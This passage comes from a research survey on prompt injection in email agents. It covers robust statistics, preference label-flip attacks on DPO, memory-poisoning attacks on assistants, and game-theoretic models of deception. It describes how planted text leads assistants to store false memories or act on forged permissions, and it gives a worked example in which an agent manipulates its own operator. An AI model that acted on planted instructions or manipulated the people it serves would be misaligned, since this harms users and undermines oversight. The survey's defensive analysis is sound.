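Liu and colleagues' theorem covers a variant that compares pairs of policies. The batch size $b$ must be at most $1/(3\varepsilon)$. This gives at least $3\varepsilon N$ batches and at most $\varepsilon N$ false records, so at least two thirds of the batches contain no false record. The payments just meet this condition, with one false record in nine and batches of three. A batch must contain at least one record, so the rule can only work for corruption rates up to one third, although Liu and colleagues define the problem for any rate below one half.

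They prove that, with high probability, the squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N} + \tau$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ sets the probability that the guarantee fails, and $\tau$ is the value that the optimization reaches. The first term shrinks as data accumulate. The second includes a part proportional to $\varepsilon$, which does not shrink, for the same reason that 10,000 records left as wide a range as 100. The proof assumes that the expert's policy is among a finite number of candidates. In practice the program searches with a heuristic that may not find the best policy, which also adds to $\tau$.

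Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with 60,000 records. With 20% of the records corrupted, it performed nearly as well as ordinary imitation did on clean data, while ordinary imitation on the corrupted data failed badly. But they corrupted randomly chosen records by giving them extreme or random actions. A real attacker could choose which records to change and might make them look ordinary.

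### False labels on comparisons

When developers tune a language model on people's choices between answers, an attacker can corrupt the data by swapping the labels that say which answer is better. Mandal and colleagues first estimate a reward by *trimmed* maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward $\theta$ and the subset $S$ of the data that fit each other best:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\ \sum_{n \in S} \log P_\theta(o^n \mid x^n)$$

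Here $o^n$ is the label on comparison $n$, and $x^n$ is the difference between the two options' features. The method ignores the worst-fitting fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels.

Trimming can reduce or increase the error in an estimate based on the 70 recorded choices of A. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best-fitting 80 records are all 70 A's and 10 of the B's, so the trimmed estimate is that the user chooses A 87.5% of the time. If the true rate was 90% and an attacker lowered the recorded rate to 70%, trimming nearly undoes the damage. But if the user had no preference and the attacker rewrote 20 B's as A's, the true rate is 50%, and the untrimmed estimate of 70% is closer. Trimming discards records from the minority, so it helps an attacker who has already created a false majority.

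Mandal and colleagues allow for such errors with a pessimistic method, which builds a set of plausible rewards around the estimate and chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set. They prove a bound on how much worse this policy can be than the best one, which depends on how well the data cover the relevant situations. With the best coverage, the bound is almost proportional to $\varepsilon$, so reducing corruption from 10% to 1% makes it nearly 10 times smaller. Under weaker coverage conditions, the bound grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and the same reduction makes it only about 3.2 or 1.8 times smaller. The proofs also assume that rewards depend linearly on known features, that honest labels follow the noisy-choice formula, and that the learner knows a value for $\varepsilon$.

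Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every label its own error term instead. In their method, R³M, the probability that a person prefers answer $w$ to answer $\ell$ in comparison $i$ is

$$P(w \succ \ell) = \sigma\big(r(w) - r(\ell) + \delta_i\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If $\delta_i$ is zero, this is the ordinary formula. A large $\delta_i$ lets the model fit a label that contradicts the reward without changing the reward. Since error terms could fit every label this way, training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of error, which keeps most of them at zero. In ordinary training, a label influences the reward more strongly the more the two disagree, up to a strength of 1. It follows from the R³M formulas that a label's influence there never exceeds $\lambda$.

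Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the reward is at most of the order of $(s + |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|)/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ the number of false labels, and $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ the number of combinations of situation and action. If $s$ is small compared to $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$, the learner does about as well as with clean data. As data accumulate, the bound approaches zero only if false labels grow more slowly than the data, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in 1,000,000. If attackers always control 1% of the labels, the bound stays above zero however much data is collected. The theorem also assumes a limited number of situations and a bound on each error term. The method did better than standard training in tests with simulated robots and with a language model, but the errors in those tests imitated careless or shortsighted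 people, not attackers.

Some labels are more likely to be false than others. In Xu, Ye and colleagues' *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), a small model estimates a separate probability of error for each label. It uses the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and how clearly the model being trained prefers one of them. If the estimate exceeds one half, training can treat the label as evidence for the opposite preference. An agent could similarly assign a high probability of error to any claim about the user in a stranger's email. But wording and length would be poor clues, because the attacker chooses both.

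### When attackers choose which labels to flip

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who chooses which preference labels to flip so as to do the most harm. The attack targets direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward. The proofs use a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of known features.

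In this model, flipping a comparison's label changes its effect on training by a fixed amount that depends only on how different the two answers' features are. The defender can therefore calculate how much damage flipping each label could do without knowing which labels are false. *Trim-K* removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest potential damage, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. *Soft-Trim-K* keeps them but reduces their weight.

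If $K$ is at least the true number of flips, the attack's remaining influence on each training step is at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, where $\delta$ is the most damage that any comparison left could do. Discarding good data adds a bias that this bound doesn't include. The guarantee doesn't apply if $K$ is too low, but raising $K$ more than necessary discards extra honest labels.

Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels (48,000 of 160,000) in a training set of human preferences. They measured how far each trained model was from one trained on clean labels, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models make identical predictions. When the attacker flipped the comparisons that could do the most damage, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K to 0.064. This attack is a favorable test for Trim-K, which removes exactly the comparisons that such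 an attacker would flip.

A second attacker chose which labels to flip to push the model toward a particular target. Against this attack, Yang and colleagues combined their methods with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The divergence was 0.1296 with the penalty alone. Adding Trim-K reduced it by only 9.3%, to 0.1176, and adding Soft-Trim-K reduced it by only 4.9%, to 0.1232. In tests on three datasets, both combined methods beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false, but with fewer false labels, the defenses could do more harm than the attack.

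Judging evidence by the damage it could do if false seems useful for agents too. A quoted permission to send money could do a great deal of damage, so an agent that followed Trim-K would ignore it however genuine it looked. The same drawback applies, because the agent would often ignore the genuine sentences that matter most, since those could also do the most harm if forged.

### Small errors in the model of the user

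All these methods assume that the learner knows how an honest person's behavior depends on what they want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that if this assumption is slightly wrong, the error in the inferred reward can be very large, even if every record is genuine.

The proof applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any model of the person, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half of its largest possible value. The demonstrated actions are also the ones this person was most likely to take. The person's behavior differs from the model only at those exact actions, so the difference is tiny overall but affects every action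 in the learner's data.

Their second result is more encouraging. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the inferred reward and $\theta^*$ the true one, and let $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi^*$ be the assumed and true behavior. Under an additional condition with a constant $c > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

so a better model of the person guarantees a smaller limit on the error. The condition is called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, but in their experiments, including a moon-landing game with human players, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

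They consider the bad case unlikely in practice because someone would have to construct it deliberately, but an attacker may do that in an inbox. In the earlier example, a forged permission in one of every 100 threads was enough to lower the correct posterior from 0.84 to 0.47. Yet the KL divergence between the true and assumed chances of seeing such a quotation without authorization is only about 0.01. A guarantee about average error does not help much here, because the agent's model is accurate for the great majority of threads but badly wrong for those that contain a quotation, the only ones where its accuracy matters.

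### Why a single session is different

Most of the conditions in these theorems don't hold for an agent that has just received a request and opened an inbox. The user may have written one line and outsiders several pages, so the corruption rate could be close to 1. The agent also has no reliable upper limit on the rate, because anyone can add to an inbox and an attacker decides how much to write. The contamination model, by contrast, assumes a fixed number of records.

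An agent also gets little repeated evidence about any one preference. The 100 choices between A and B all concern the same preference, but in one session an agent may need to know whether the user wants a confirmation sent, which account an invoice belongs to, and whether a meeting can move. It may have only one piece of evidence about each, and taking a median can't correct a single corrupted observation.

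A colleague's sincere email expresses the colleague's preferences, not the user's, so even honest emails are not clean data in the sense the theorems require.

Outlier detection does not solve this either. The near-target orders and the planted bill worked because they fit the user's request. A method that flags evidence inconsistent with the rest would be less likely to flag them than to flag some of the user's real but unusual wishes.

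If a method has some trusted data, the rest can be less reliable. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) assumes that the learner has a small set of demonstrations known to be genuine. The method splits each remaining demonstration into parts and compares them with the trusted set, so it can keep the good parts of a demonstration that an attacker has partly altered. It can also accept an unfamiliar part that earns nearly as much reward as the trusted version.

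For an agent, the trusted reference would be whatever the user typed directly. It could use the real bill in an email and ignore an added request to change a password, because the user only asked it to pay the bill. But the user didn't say which account number is right. Dasgupta's learner was learning to play a game and could check a doubtful part against the score, whereas an agent that pays the wrong account may not find out until the real supplier complains.

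### Preferences stored over many sessions

Robust methods are more likely to work on a profile that an assistant builds over months, such as a record of which airline the user books, how formal their emails are, and which suppliers they choose. The same preferences come up repeatedly, the user supplies most of the evidence, and an attacker may have reached only a few sessions.

An attacker who reaches even one session can cause lasting harm. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes *sleeper memory poisoning*, in which text planted in a web page or document causes an assistant to store an invented fact about its user. The false memory can affect a later conversation, when the page is no longer in the assistant's context. The attack worked on assistants from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, and the same planted text worked on several of them. Defenses that rely on instructions in the prompt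 gave inconsistent results across models and against attackers who adapted.

A stored memory also gains credibility. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), which studies attacks through social media posts, explains that an assistant receives its memories as trusted context, so one planted entry can influence every request that recalls it. The attacker doesn't need access to the memory. In *MemoryDojo*'s (2026) tests, the attacker only changes what a tool returns during one session, and the agent's own software saves that session and supplies parts of it in later ones.

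Having mostly genuine memories may not protect an assistant, because it usually retrieves only the few that best match the request. Suppose a profile has 1,000 entries, and an attacker has planted three that closely match a likely request. If the assistant retrieves five entries, including those three, the corruption rate is 0.3% in the profile but 60% in what the assistant reads. This may help explain why, in *ER-MIA* (2026), planted memories made answers worse even when the correct memories were still there. A robust method would have to work on the whole profile before retrieval, for instance by computing the user's usual supplier from all past orders.

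The result would also depend on whether the method counts notes or sessions. Suppose 30 sessions each produced three honest notes about the user's preferred supplier, and an attacker planted 100 notes in one of them. The attacker wins 100 to 90 if each note gets one vote, but the user wins 29 to 1 if each session does. Counting by session resembles the median of means, except that its batches are sessions rather than random groups. It fails if the attacker can reach many sessions, or if the agent counts its own mistaken orders as evidence.

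People change their minds, which makes the problem harder. If someone who has chosen aisle seats 40 times asks for a window seat because of a knee injury, a robust estimate will treat the new request as an outlier. *CAPTURE* (2026) addresses how to tell a real change of preference from a poisoned memory. In its comparison, a simple defense based only on each memory's source did better than CAPTURE's own method when the attack came through an untrusted channel, but lost that advantage when the user and the attacker wrote the same kind of sentence.

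Tracking the source of stored data can be very effective against attacks, but it can also prevent the agent from completing legitimate tasks. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent that keeps a security label on everything it saves. In their example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. On Tuesday the account number is still labeled untrusted, so the agent cannot use it for an action that requires trusted input. On a version of AgentDojo with several requests in sequence, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. But when there was no attack, turning on the label checks lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many legitimate tasks depend on untrusted data. The system protects stored results and does not estimate preferences.

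*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes defenses against memory poisoning as an emerging area with limited dedicated work. Researchers have tested the robust learning methods above on simulated robots, taxi routes, games and preference datasets, but not on agents that read planted text, so the case for using them against prompt injection is still untested.

The argument also applies only to preferences that show up repeatedly. A user's permission to send messages to outsiders, or a supplier's new account number, may appear in a profile only once. An attacker then has to forge only one entry, however long the profile is, just as they would have to forge only one instruction.

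## What changes when the evidence comes from a strategic opponent?

A forger who has to plant only one entry will choose the one that the agent is most likely to believe. Many robust statistical methods allow for this, but they assume a fixed limit on the attacker's share of the data. An attacker can decide how much to forge after seeing how the agent interprets its evidence. If agents accept quoted permissions because forgeries are rare, attackers have a reason to forge them, and forgeries become common.

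Game theory studies situations like this, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy.

### Words that cost nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and, in effect, reports only which range the truth lies in.

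Suppose a supplier knows how urgent an order is on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The buyer's assistant wants to give the order the priority it deserves, and the supplier wants 0.1 more than that. The assistant can't trust an exact number, because the supplier would inflate it. The most the supplier can credibly convey is whether the urgency is above or below 0.3. The assistant then sets the priority at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.65 for "above" and 0.15 for "below". A supplier whose order has an urgency of exactly 0.3 wants a priority of 0.4, halfway between those two, so it has no preference between the messages. If the supplier wanted 0.25 more than the order deserved, its messages would carry no information.

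The extreme cases are simpler. If sender and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one player's gain is always the other's loss (a *zero-sum* game), then, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains, every equilibrium gives both players what they would get if the sender babbled, meaning that it sent messages unrelated to the facts. Neither player does worse than this, because the receiver can always ignore the messages and the sender can always babble. Neither can do better, because the other would then do worse.

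An email attacker's interests are rarely the exact opposite of the user's, and the zero-sum result does not extend to players who merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders. But a similar argument applies to the confirmation in Michelle's inbox. Someone who wants the agent to send something, whether or not Michelle has authorized it, will write the sentence that makes sending most likely. If the agent knew such a person had written the confirmation, it would expect the same sentence with or without authorization, so its estimate that Michelle had authorized sending would stay at the prior of 5%.

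### A thief who hides what he wants

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the cooperating players of the assistance game with an attacker and a defender, and whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. Only the attacker knows the true reward parameter $\theta$. Both players see the state of the world and each other's past actions, but neither sees any rewards until the game is over. The paper's main application is computer security, where a defender may not know whether an intruder wants payment details or control of physical equipment.

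After the attacker takes action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule would update the defender's belief $b$ like this:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(a \mid s, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that an attacker with goal $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Ordinary IRL gets this probability from the noisy-choice formula. In this game, the attacker chooses $\pi$, knowing that the defender will draw conclusions from its actions. The defender does not know $\pi$, so it cannot compute the posterior.

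Zhang and colleagues' defender therefore does without one. It solves a second, imaginary game in which the attacker may pick its own goal and each goal carries a bonus or a penalty. The defender updates these amounts using only what it can see and chooses the strategy that does best against the worst-case attacker. Zhang and colleagues prove that both games break down into single steps, so a computer can approximate the solution.

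They illustrate the benefit with a thief and a guard, who each go to either a museum or a gallery in each of two rounds. A theft from the museum is worth $\theta$ to the thief, and one from the gallery is worth $1-\theta$. Either is worth half as much if the guard is in the same building. Records of earlier thefts show that $\theta$ was 1/3, so a guard who relies on them protects the gallery. But the thief's preferences have changed, and $\theta$ is now 2/3. The thief robs the unguarded museum twice, for a total of 4/3.

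A guard with no records tosses a coin in the first round, so the thief, who goes to the museum, gets 1/2 on average. The guard concludes that the thief prefers the museum and protects it in the second round. The thief then gets 1/3, for a total of 5/6.

This guard is still too trusting. With the same payoffs, the thief could go to the gallery first and get only 1/4 on average. The guard would then protect the gallery, and the thief would take 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12. So the thief gains by bluffing if the guard takes the first move at face value. This guard still does slightly better than one who tosses a coin both times, against whom the thief would get 1.

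In simulated attacks on random computer networks, the intruder gained less against Zhang and colleagues' defender than against one that had learned an intruder's goal from past attacks. The comparison gave their method an advantage, because the intruder's goal had generally changed since those attacks. They think their defender did better because a deceptive attacker must eventually pursue its real goal, which reveals it. This helps little against a forged email, because the attacker already has the confirmation by the time the agent could learn anything from having sent it.

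### People who exaggerate to a shared robot

Evidence can be misleading even when nobody is an enemy. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences, for instance by maximizing the sum of their rewards. Each person may have a reason to misrepresent what they want so that the robot favors them.

They apply the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting. It concerns *straightforward* procedures, in which everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves compared with what the robot does afterward, a deterministic straightforward procedure must either allow only two possible outcomes or let a single person choose. Gibbard's 1978 extension to procedures that involve chance is similarly restrictive.

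The designer of an assistant with one user wants that person alone to choose, so the theorem is no obstacle. The difficulty is knowing which words come from the user.

Fickinger and colleagues show what can go wrong when a learner does not keep track of this. Their robot combines two people's routes across a small grid into one dataset, uses *maximum-entropy IRL* to infer a single reward function from it, and acts on that function. Maximum-entropy IRL is a standard method that looks for a reward function whose behavior matches the average features of the demonstrations, such as the time spent on each kind of terrain.

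The second person can exploit the averaging. Let $\phi_1$ be the features of the first person's route and $\phi^*$ the features that the second person wants the robot's behavior to have. The two routes average to $\phi^*$ if the second person's route has the features

$$2\phi^* - \phi_1$$

Suppose the second person wants the robot to spend 20 of its 40 steps on grass, and the first person's route has no grass. If the second person demonstrates this honestly, the two routes average 10 steps on grass, but a demonstration that stays on grass for all 40 steps raises the average to 20. Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a route close to this target, while also counting what the second person enjoys or loses during the demonstration.

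The test used a grid of 5 by 6 squares with three features and routes of 40 steps. The second person's reward weights were always (0.9, 1, 0). When the first person's weights were (1, 0, 0), which overlap with these, the second person did best by showing their true favorite route. When the first person's weights were (0, 0, 1), the program found a misleading route that served the second person better. This one constructed case shows that the method can reward lying, but it doesn't measure a success rate.

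An agent that forms a single view of its user's wishes from everything it reads is in a similar position. It treats a stranger's email as a demonstration of what the user wants, so the email's author can exaggerate to cancel out what the user said.

### Making lies expensive

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is a second game in which people give demonstrations by repeatedly choosing among several options, and receive whichever option they choose each time. The robot sees the choices but not how much anyone enjoyed the results, and afterward it makes one choice for everybody. A person who wants to mislead the robot has to keep taking options they like less.

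Let $R^*$ be the value of a person's favorite option, $\Delta$ the smallest amount by which any less preferred option falls short of it, and $T$ the number of choices they make. Someone who picks a favorite in less than a share $\gamma$ of their choices loses more than $(1-\gamma)T\Delta$ by doing so. Since the robot acts only once, they can gain at most $R^*$ from misleading it. Lying this often is therefore always worse than honesty if

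$$T > \frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}$$

If the favorite is worth 0.5 and the next best option 0.4, then after more than 50 choices, nobody gains by being dishonest in more than 10% of them.

With few choices, the protection is modest. Fickinger and colleagues compared demonstrating a preference with announcing it, for three people who vote on three options and demonstrate once. Demonstrating removed the incentive to lie in one ninth of all possible combinations of preferences and never created a new incentive to lie. Even honest choices reveal only what people like best, so the robot may not find the best compromise, because it does not know how much they would mind their second choice.

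### An agent that distorts its own evidence

An agent can also corrupt what it learns from its user without any outsider being involved. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which an agent playing an assistance game does better, by its own estimate, if it manipulates the person it serves.

An operator is equally likely to want any of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The agent first decides whether to manipulate the operator, then hears which action they ask for, and then acts. Without manipulation, the operator reports their preference accurately. Manipulation shifts the report by one, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. An agent that knows this can recover the true preference by shifting the report back by one.

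Under the payoffs in the example, the operator gets 2/3 on average if the agent leaves them alone and does what they ask, and more than 2/3 if the agent manipulates them and decodes the answer correctly. An agent that is sure of its model will therefore manipulate the operator, even though its only aim is to serve them.

But the operator may respond to manipulation differently. Suppose the report shifts by two instead of one:

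| Operator wants | Report if it shifts by 1 | Agent's action | Report if it shifts by 2 | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent now chooses wrongly every time, and the average value drops to −2/3, which is worse than the 0 the operator would get if the agent shut down. The honest policy is worth 2/3 with either operator. Carey and Everitt's text describes the second operator as accurate even when manipulated, but their solution only works for a shift of two.

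The confidence an agent needs before it manipulates depends on the extra gain. If correct decoding were worth 0.7, the agent would need to be about 98% sure that the shift is one. An agent that is overconfident in its model could easily reach that threshold.

Any agent that tries to correct for tampering by an outsider has the same weakness. A correction works only if the agent knows how the tampering changes the message, and an attacker who knows the correction can change the tampering. Getting the user's answer through a channel that nobody has tampered with is safer than trying to repair a distorted answer.

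### Noticing a trick without understanding it

An agent may face an attacker whose methods it cannot model. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) starts from players who differ in how deeply they reason about each other. A level −1 player simply reacts. A level 0 player assumes that everyone else is at level −1 and infers their goals from their behavior, as in inverse reinforcement learning. A level 1 player can simulate a level 0 player and predict what it will conclude. Players can model only those at lower levels, so a level 0 player never considers that someone might be trying to deceive it.

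Alon and colleagues tested this in a repeated *ultimatum game*. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. A level 0 receiver believes the sender either makes random offers or is one of two self-interested types. Refusing a low offer may persuade a self-interested sender to offer more later, but it has no effect on a sender whose offers are random.

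A level 1 sender can exploit this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random, and then lowers its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to make a series of low offers as any other series. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's type.

Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver two tests, in a system they call the ℵ-IPOMDP (after the Hebrew letter aleph and a standard model of agents who reason about each other's beliefs):

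- *Is the pattern typical?* The receiver simulates many series of offers from each type of sender it knows and compresses them with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive series shrink more. If the real series shrinks unusually much or unusually little, that type of sender probably did not produce it.
- *Is the reward typical?* The receiver also simulates how much it would have earned by now from each type, and checks whether its actual earnings are within the normal range.

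If no known type of sender passes both tests, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and refuses all further offers. Refusing hurts the receiver too, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee the refusal and try to avoid triggering it.

The deceptive senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and give away more. With one setting of the tests, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Alon and colleagues found a similar result in a zero-sum game. A level 2 player had been exploiting a level 1 player's bluffs, until the level 1 player noticed that its opponent's behavior didn't fit any opponent it could model. It then switched to the move with the best worst case, which ended the exploitation and left both players earning nothing.

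The tests can also do harm. Strict settings often flagged senders who really were random, and the receiver then lost money by refusing their offers. Against one of the deceivers, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no tests. No setting was best against every sender. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a deceiver with a good model of the receiver can predict exactly when the tests will flag it.

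### Who is deceiving whom?

| Situation | Who misleads | About what |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative IRL | The attacker | The attacker's own goal |
| Multi-principal assistance game | One of the principals | That principal's own preferences |
| *Human Control* | The agent | What the operator wants |
| ℵ-IPOMDP | The opponent | The opponent's own type |
| Prompt injection | An outsider | What the user wants |

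In most of these models, the learner is trying to interpret the same party that is deceiving it. None of them includes all three parties in prompt injection, which are the agent, an honest user, and an outsider who impersonates the user or alters the evidence about them.

Zhang and colleagues' defender has to find out what the attacker wants, but an email assistant can ignore the forger's goals if it can tell which words are the user's. The user, who wants the assistant to succeed, can also help by arranging in advance how to give permission.

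A small model with all three players shows why that matters. With the earlier invented figures, acting on the quoted permission stops being worthwhile once one thread in 1,600 contains a forgery. In the model, anyone can send a forgery for 1 cent, and a successful one earns the sender 50 cents.

If the agent always acted on such quotations, forging would be profitable, and forgers would keep arriving until the agent ought to stop acting on them. Forgers would leave if it never acted on them, and then it ought to start again. At equilibrium, one thread in 1,600 contains a forgery and the agent acts on 2% of the quotations, so forgers break even on average.

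At that point the agent does no better, on average, by reading quoted permissions than by ignoring them all. It disregards 98% of the user's genuine permissions, even though the user has been honest throughout. In cheap talk, a dishonest sender makes their own words worthless, but here forgers make the user's words worthless. Real agents may do better for a while, because the model assumes that forgers know how agents behave and that there is no shortage of forgers.

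### Signals that are hard to fake

Raising the cost of a forgery helps the user only if it exceeds what the forgery can earn, which is 50 cents in this model. If a forgery cost 40 cents instead of 1, the agent could act on 80% of the quotations. But forgers would still arrive until acting on a quotation was no better than ignoring it, so the user would gain nothing on average. Above 50 cents, the forgers leave. A cost that protects routine confirmations may therefore do nothing to protect a bank transfer, where a forger could earn much more.

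Fickinger and colleagues discourage lying by making liars give up things they like. This doesn't work directly on a forger, who gives up nothing by typing a false sentence. But the same idea could help an agent decide which evidence about its user to trust. If a user has paid for 40 aisle seats, a stranger would have to spend a lot of money, or get into the user's account, to create the same record. A note that the user prefers aisle seats is much easier to plant.

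*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end and *verifiable disclosure*, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. A permission typed into a window that only the user can reach is close to verifiable disclosure. If giving permission there takes no effort, the agent can also learn from its absence, because a user who wanted the confirmation sent would probably have said so.

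The weakness is that an honest user has to send the signal too, even if, like Michelle, she has already told other people what she allows. If she doesn't, an agent that reads her silence as a refusal will be wrong about what she wants. The more effort the signal takes, the more often this will happen.

### Distrust after an anomaly

The main advantage of the ℵ-IPOMDP is that the agent can become suspicious without understanding the attack. An email assistant could notice that a correspondent who has never mentioned permissions suddenly quotes one, or that a message has led it to plan something it has never done for this user.

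But Alon and colleagues' receiver can compare 12 rounds with its expectations, and it has access to its earnings. An assistant may see only one email from a stranger, and nobody tells it afterward whether sending the confirmation was a mistake.

False alarms are also a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one thread in 1,000 contains a forgery, and a test catches 80% of forgeries while wrongly flagging 1% of honest threads. Only about 7% of its alarms will be real. An assistant that stopped work at each alarm would mostly be delaying its user over honest threads, and an outsider could halt its work by sending strange emails. Refusal deters the sender in the ultimatum game because the sender loses money each time the receiver refuses, but it barely affects a forger who can write to thousands of other people. Asking the user about a flagged thread would usually be better than stopping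 work.

An attacker who knows the test can also stay within its limits, as the deceptive senders tried to do, but the limits still restrict what the attacker can take. If a user pays a supplier about $100 every month, a forged bill has to be for about $100 to look normal, and a new account number would still stand out. When a new supplier sends its first bill, the agent has no usual amount or account number to compare it with.

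## What does pragmatic inference offer when a speaker may be hostile?

An agent can't compare a new supplier's first bill with earlier ones, but it can still ask why someone would write it, and why in those words. Working out what a speaker means by reasoning about their choice of words is called *pragmatic inference*. It lets people get what they want with short requests. Most theories of it assume an honest speaker, so they need changes before they can help against a forger.

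### What a cooperative speaker leaves out

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people normally try to say what the purpose of the conversation requires, and that their listeners rely on them to do so. He called this the *cooperative principle* and divided it into maxims. Speakers should say what they believe to be true, give as much information as the listener needs, stay relevant, and be clear and brief.

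In a version of one of Grice's examples, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Her reply doesn't mention a girlfriend, but Andy assumes it is relevant, so he concludes that Steve may have a girlfriend in New York. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an *implicature*.

The *Rational Speech Acts* model expresses this reasoning in probabilities. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents the model in three layers. Let $s$ be a state of the world, $u$ something the speaker could say, and $T(u,s)$ be 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 otherwise.

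The *literal listener* only rules out the states in which the words would be false:

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto T(u,s)\,P(s)$$

The *speaker* prefers words that lead this listener to the true state, minus the cost $C(u)$ of saying them:

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid s)\,P(s)$$

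The middle formula is the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with words as the options and $\alpha$ in the role of $\beta$.

Suppose there is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker refers to one of them with the single word "blue". A literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. With $\alpha = 1$ and equal costs, that speaker would say "blue" a third of the time, while a speaker who meant the blue square would say it half of the time. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4.

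The same reasoning applies to Michelle's request. If she wants only a summary, she says "summarize". If she also wants replies, she can say "summarize" or "summarize and reply", and in the model she chooses the longer request two thirds of the time. If the agent first considers the two cases equally likely, hearing only "summarize" raises the probability that she wants no replies from 50% to 75%. The inference depends on her having thought about replies, just as the engineer's silence about lava would have been informative only if the engineer had thought of lava.

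### An assistant that relies on cooperation

CLIPS, the assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built, extends this idea from single words to plans. It assumes that the person makes a *joint plan*, which covers the assistant's actions as well as their own. The person follows their part of the plan and sometimes speaks, mentioning a few important actions from the next steps. CLIPS infers the goal from the person's movements and words.

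Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it in two simulated settings. In a puzzle game, a player tries to reach one of four gems behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys and open doors. In a virtual household, the assistant helps with tasks like setting a table. The table gives the results for 30 puzzle game problems. Precision is the share of the assistant's choices that were right, and recall is the share of all the right choices that the assistant made.

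| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Length of plan compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading, most efficient way | | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | |

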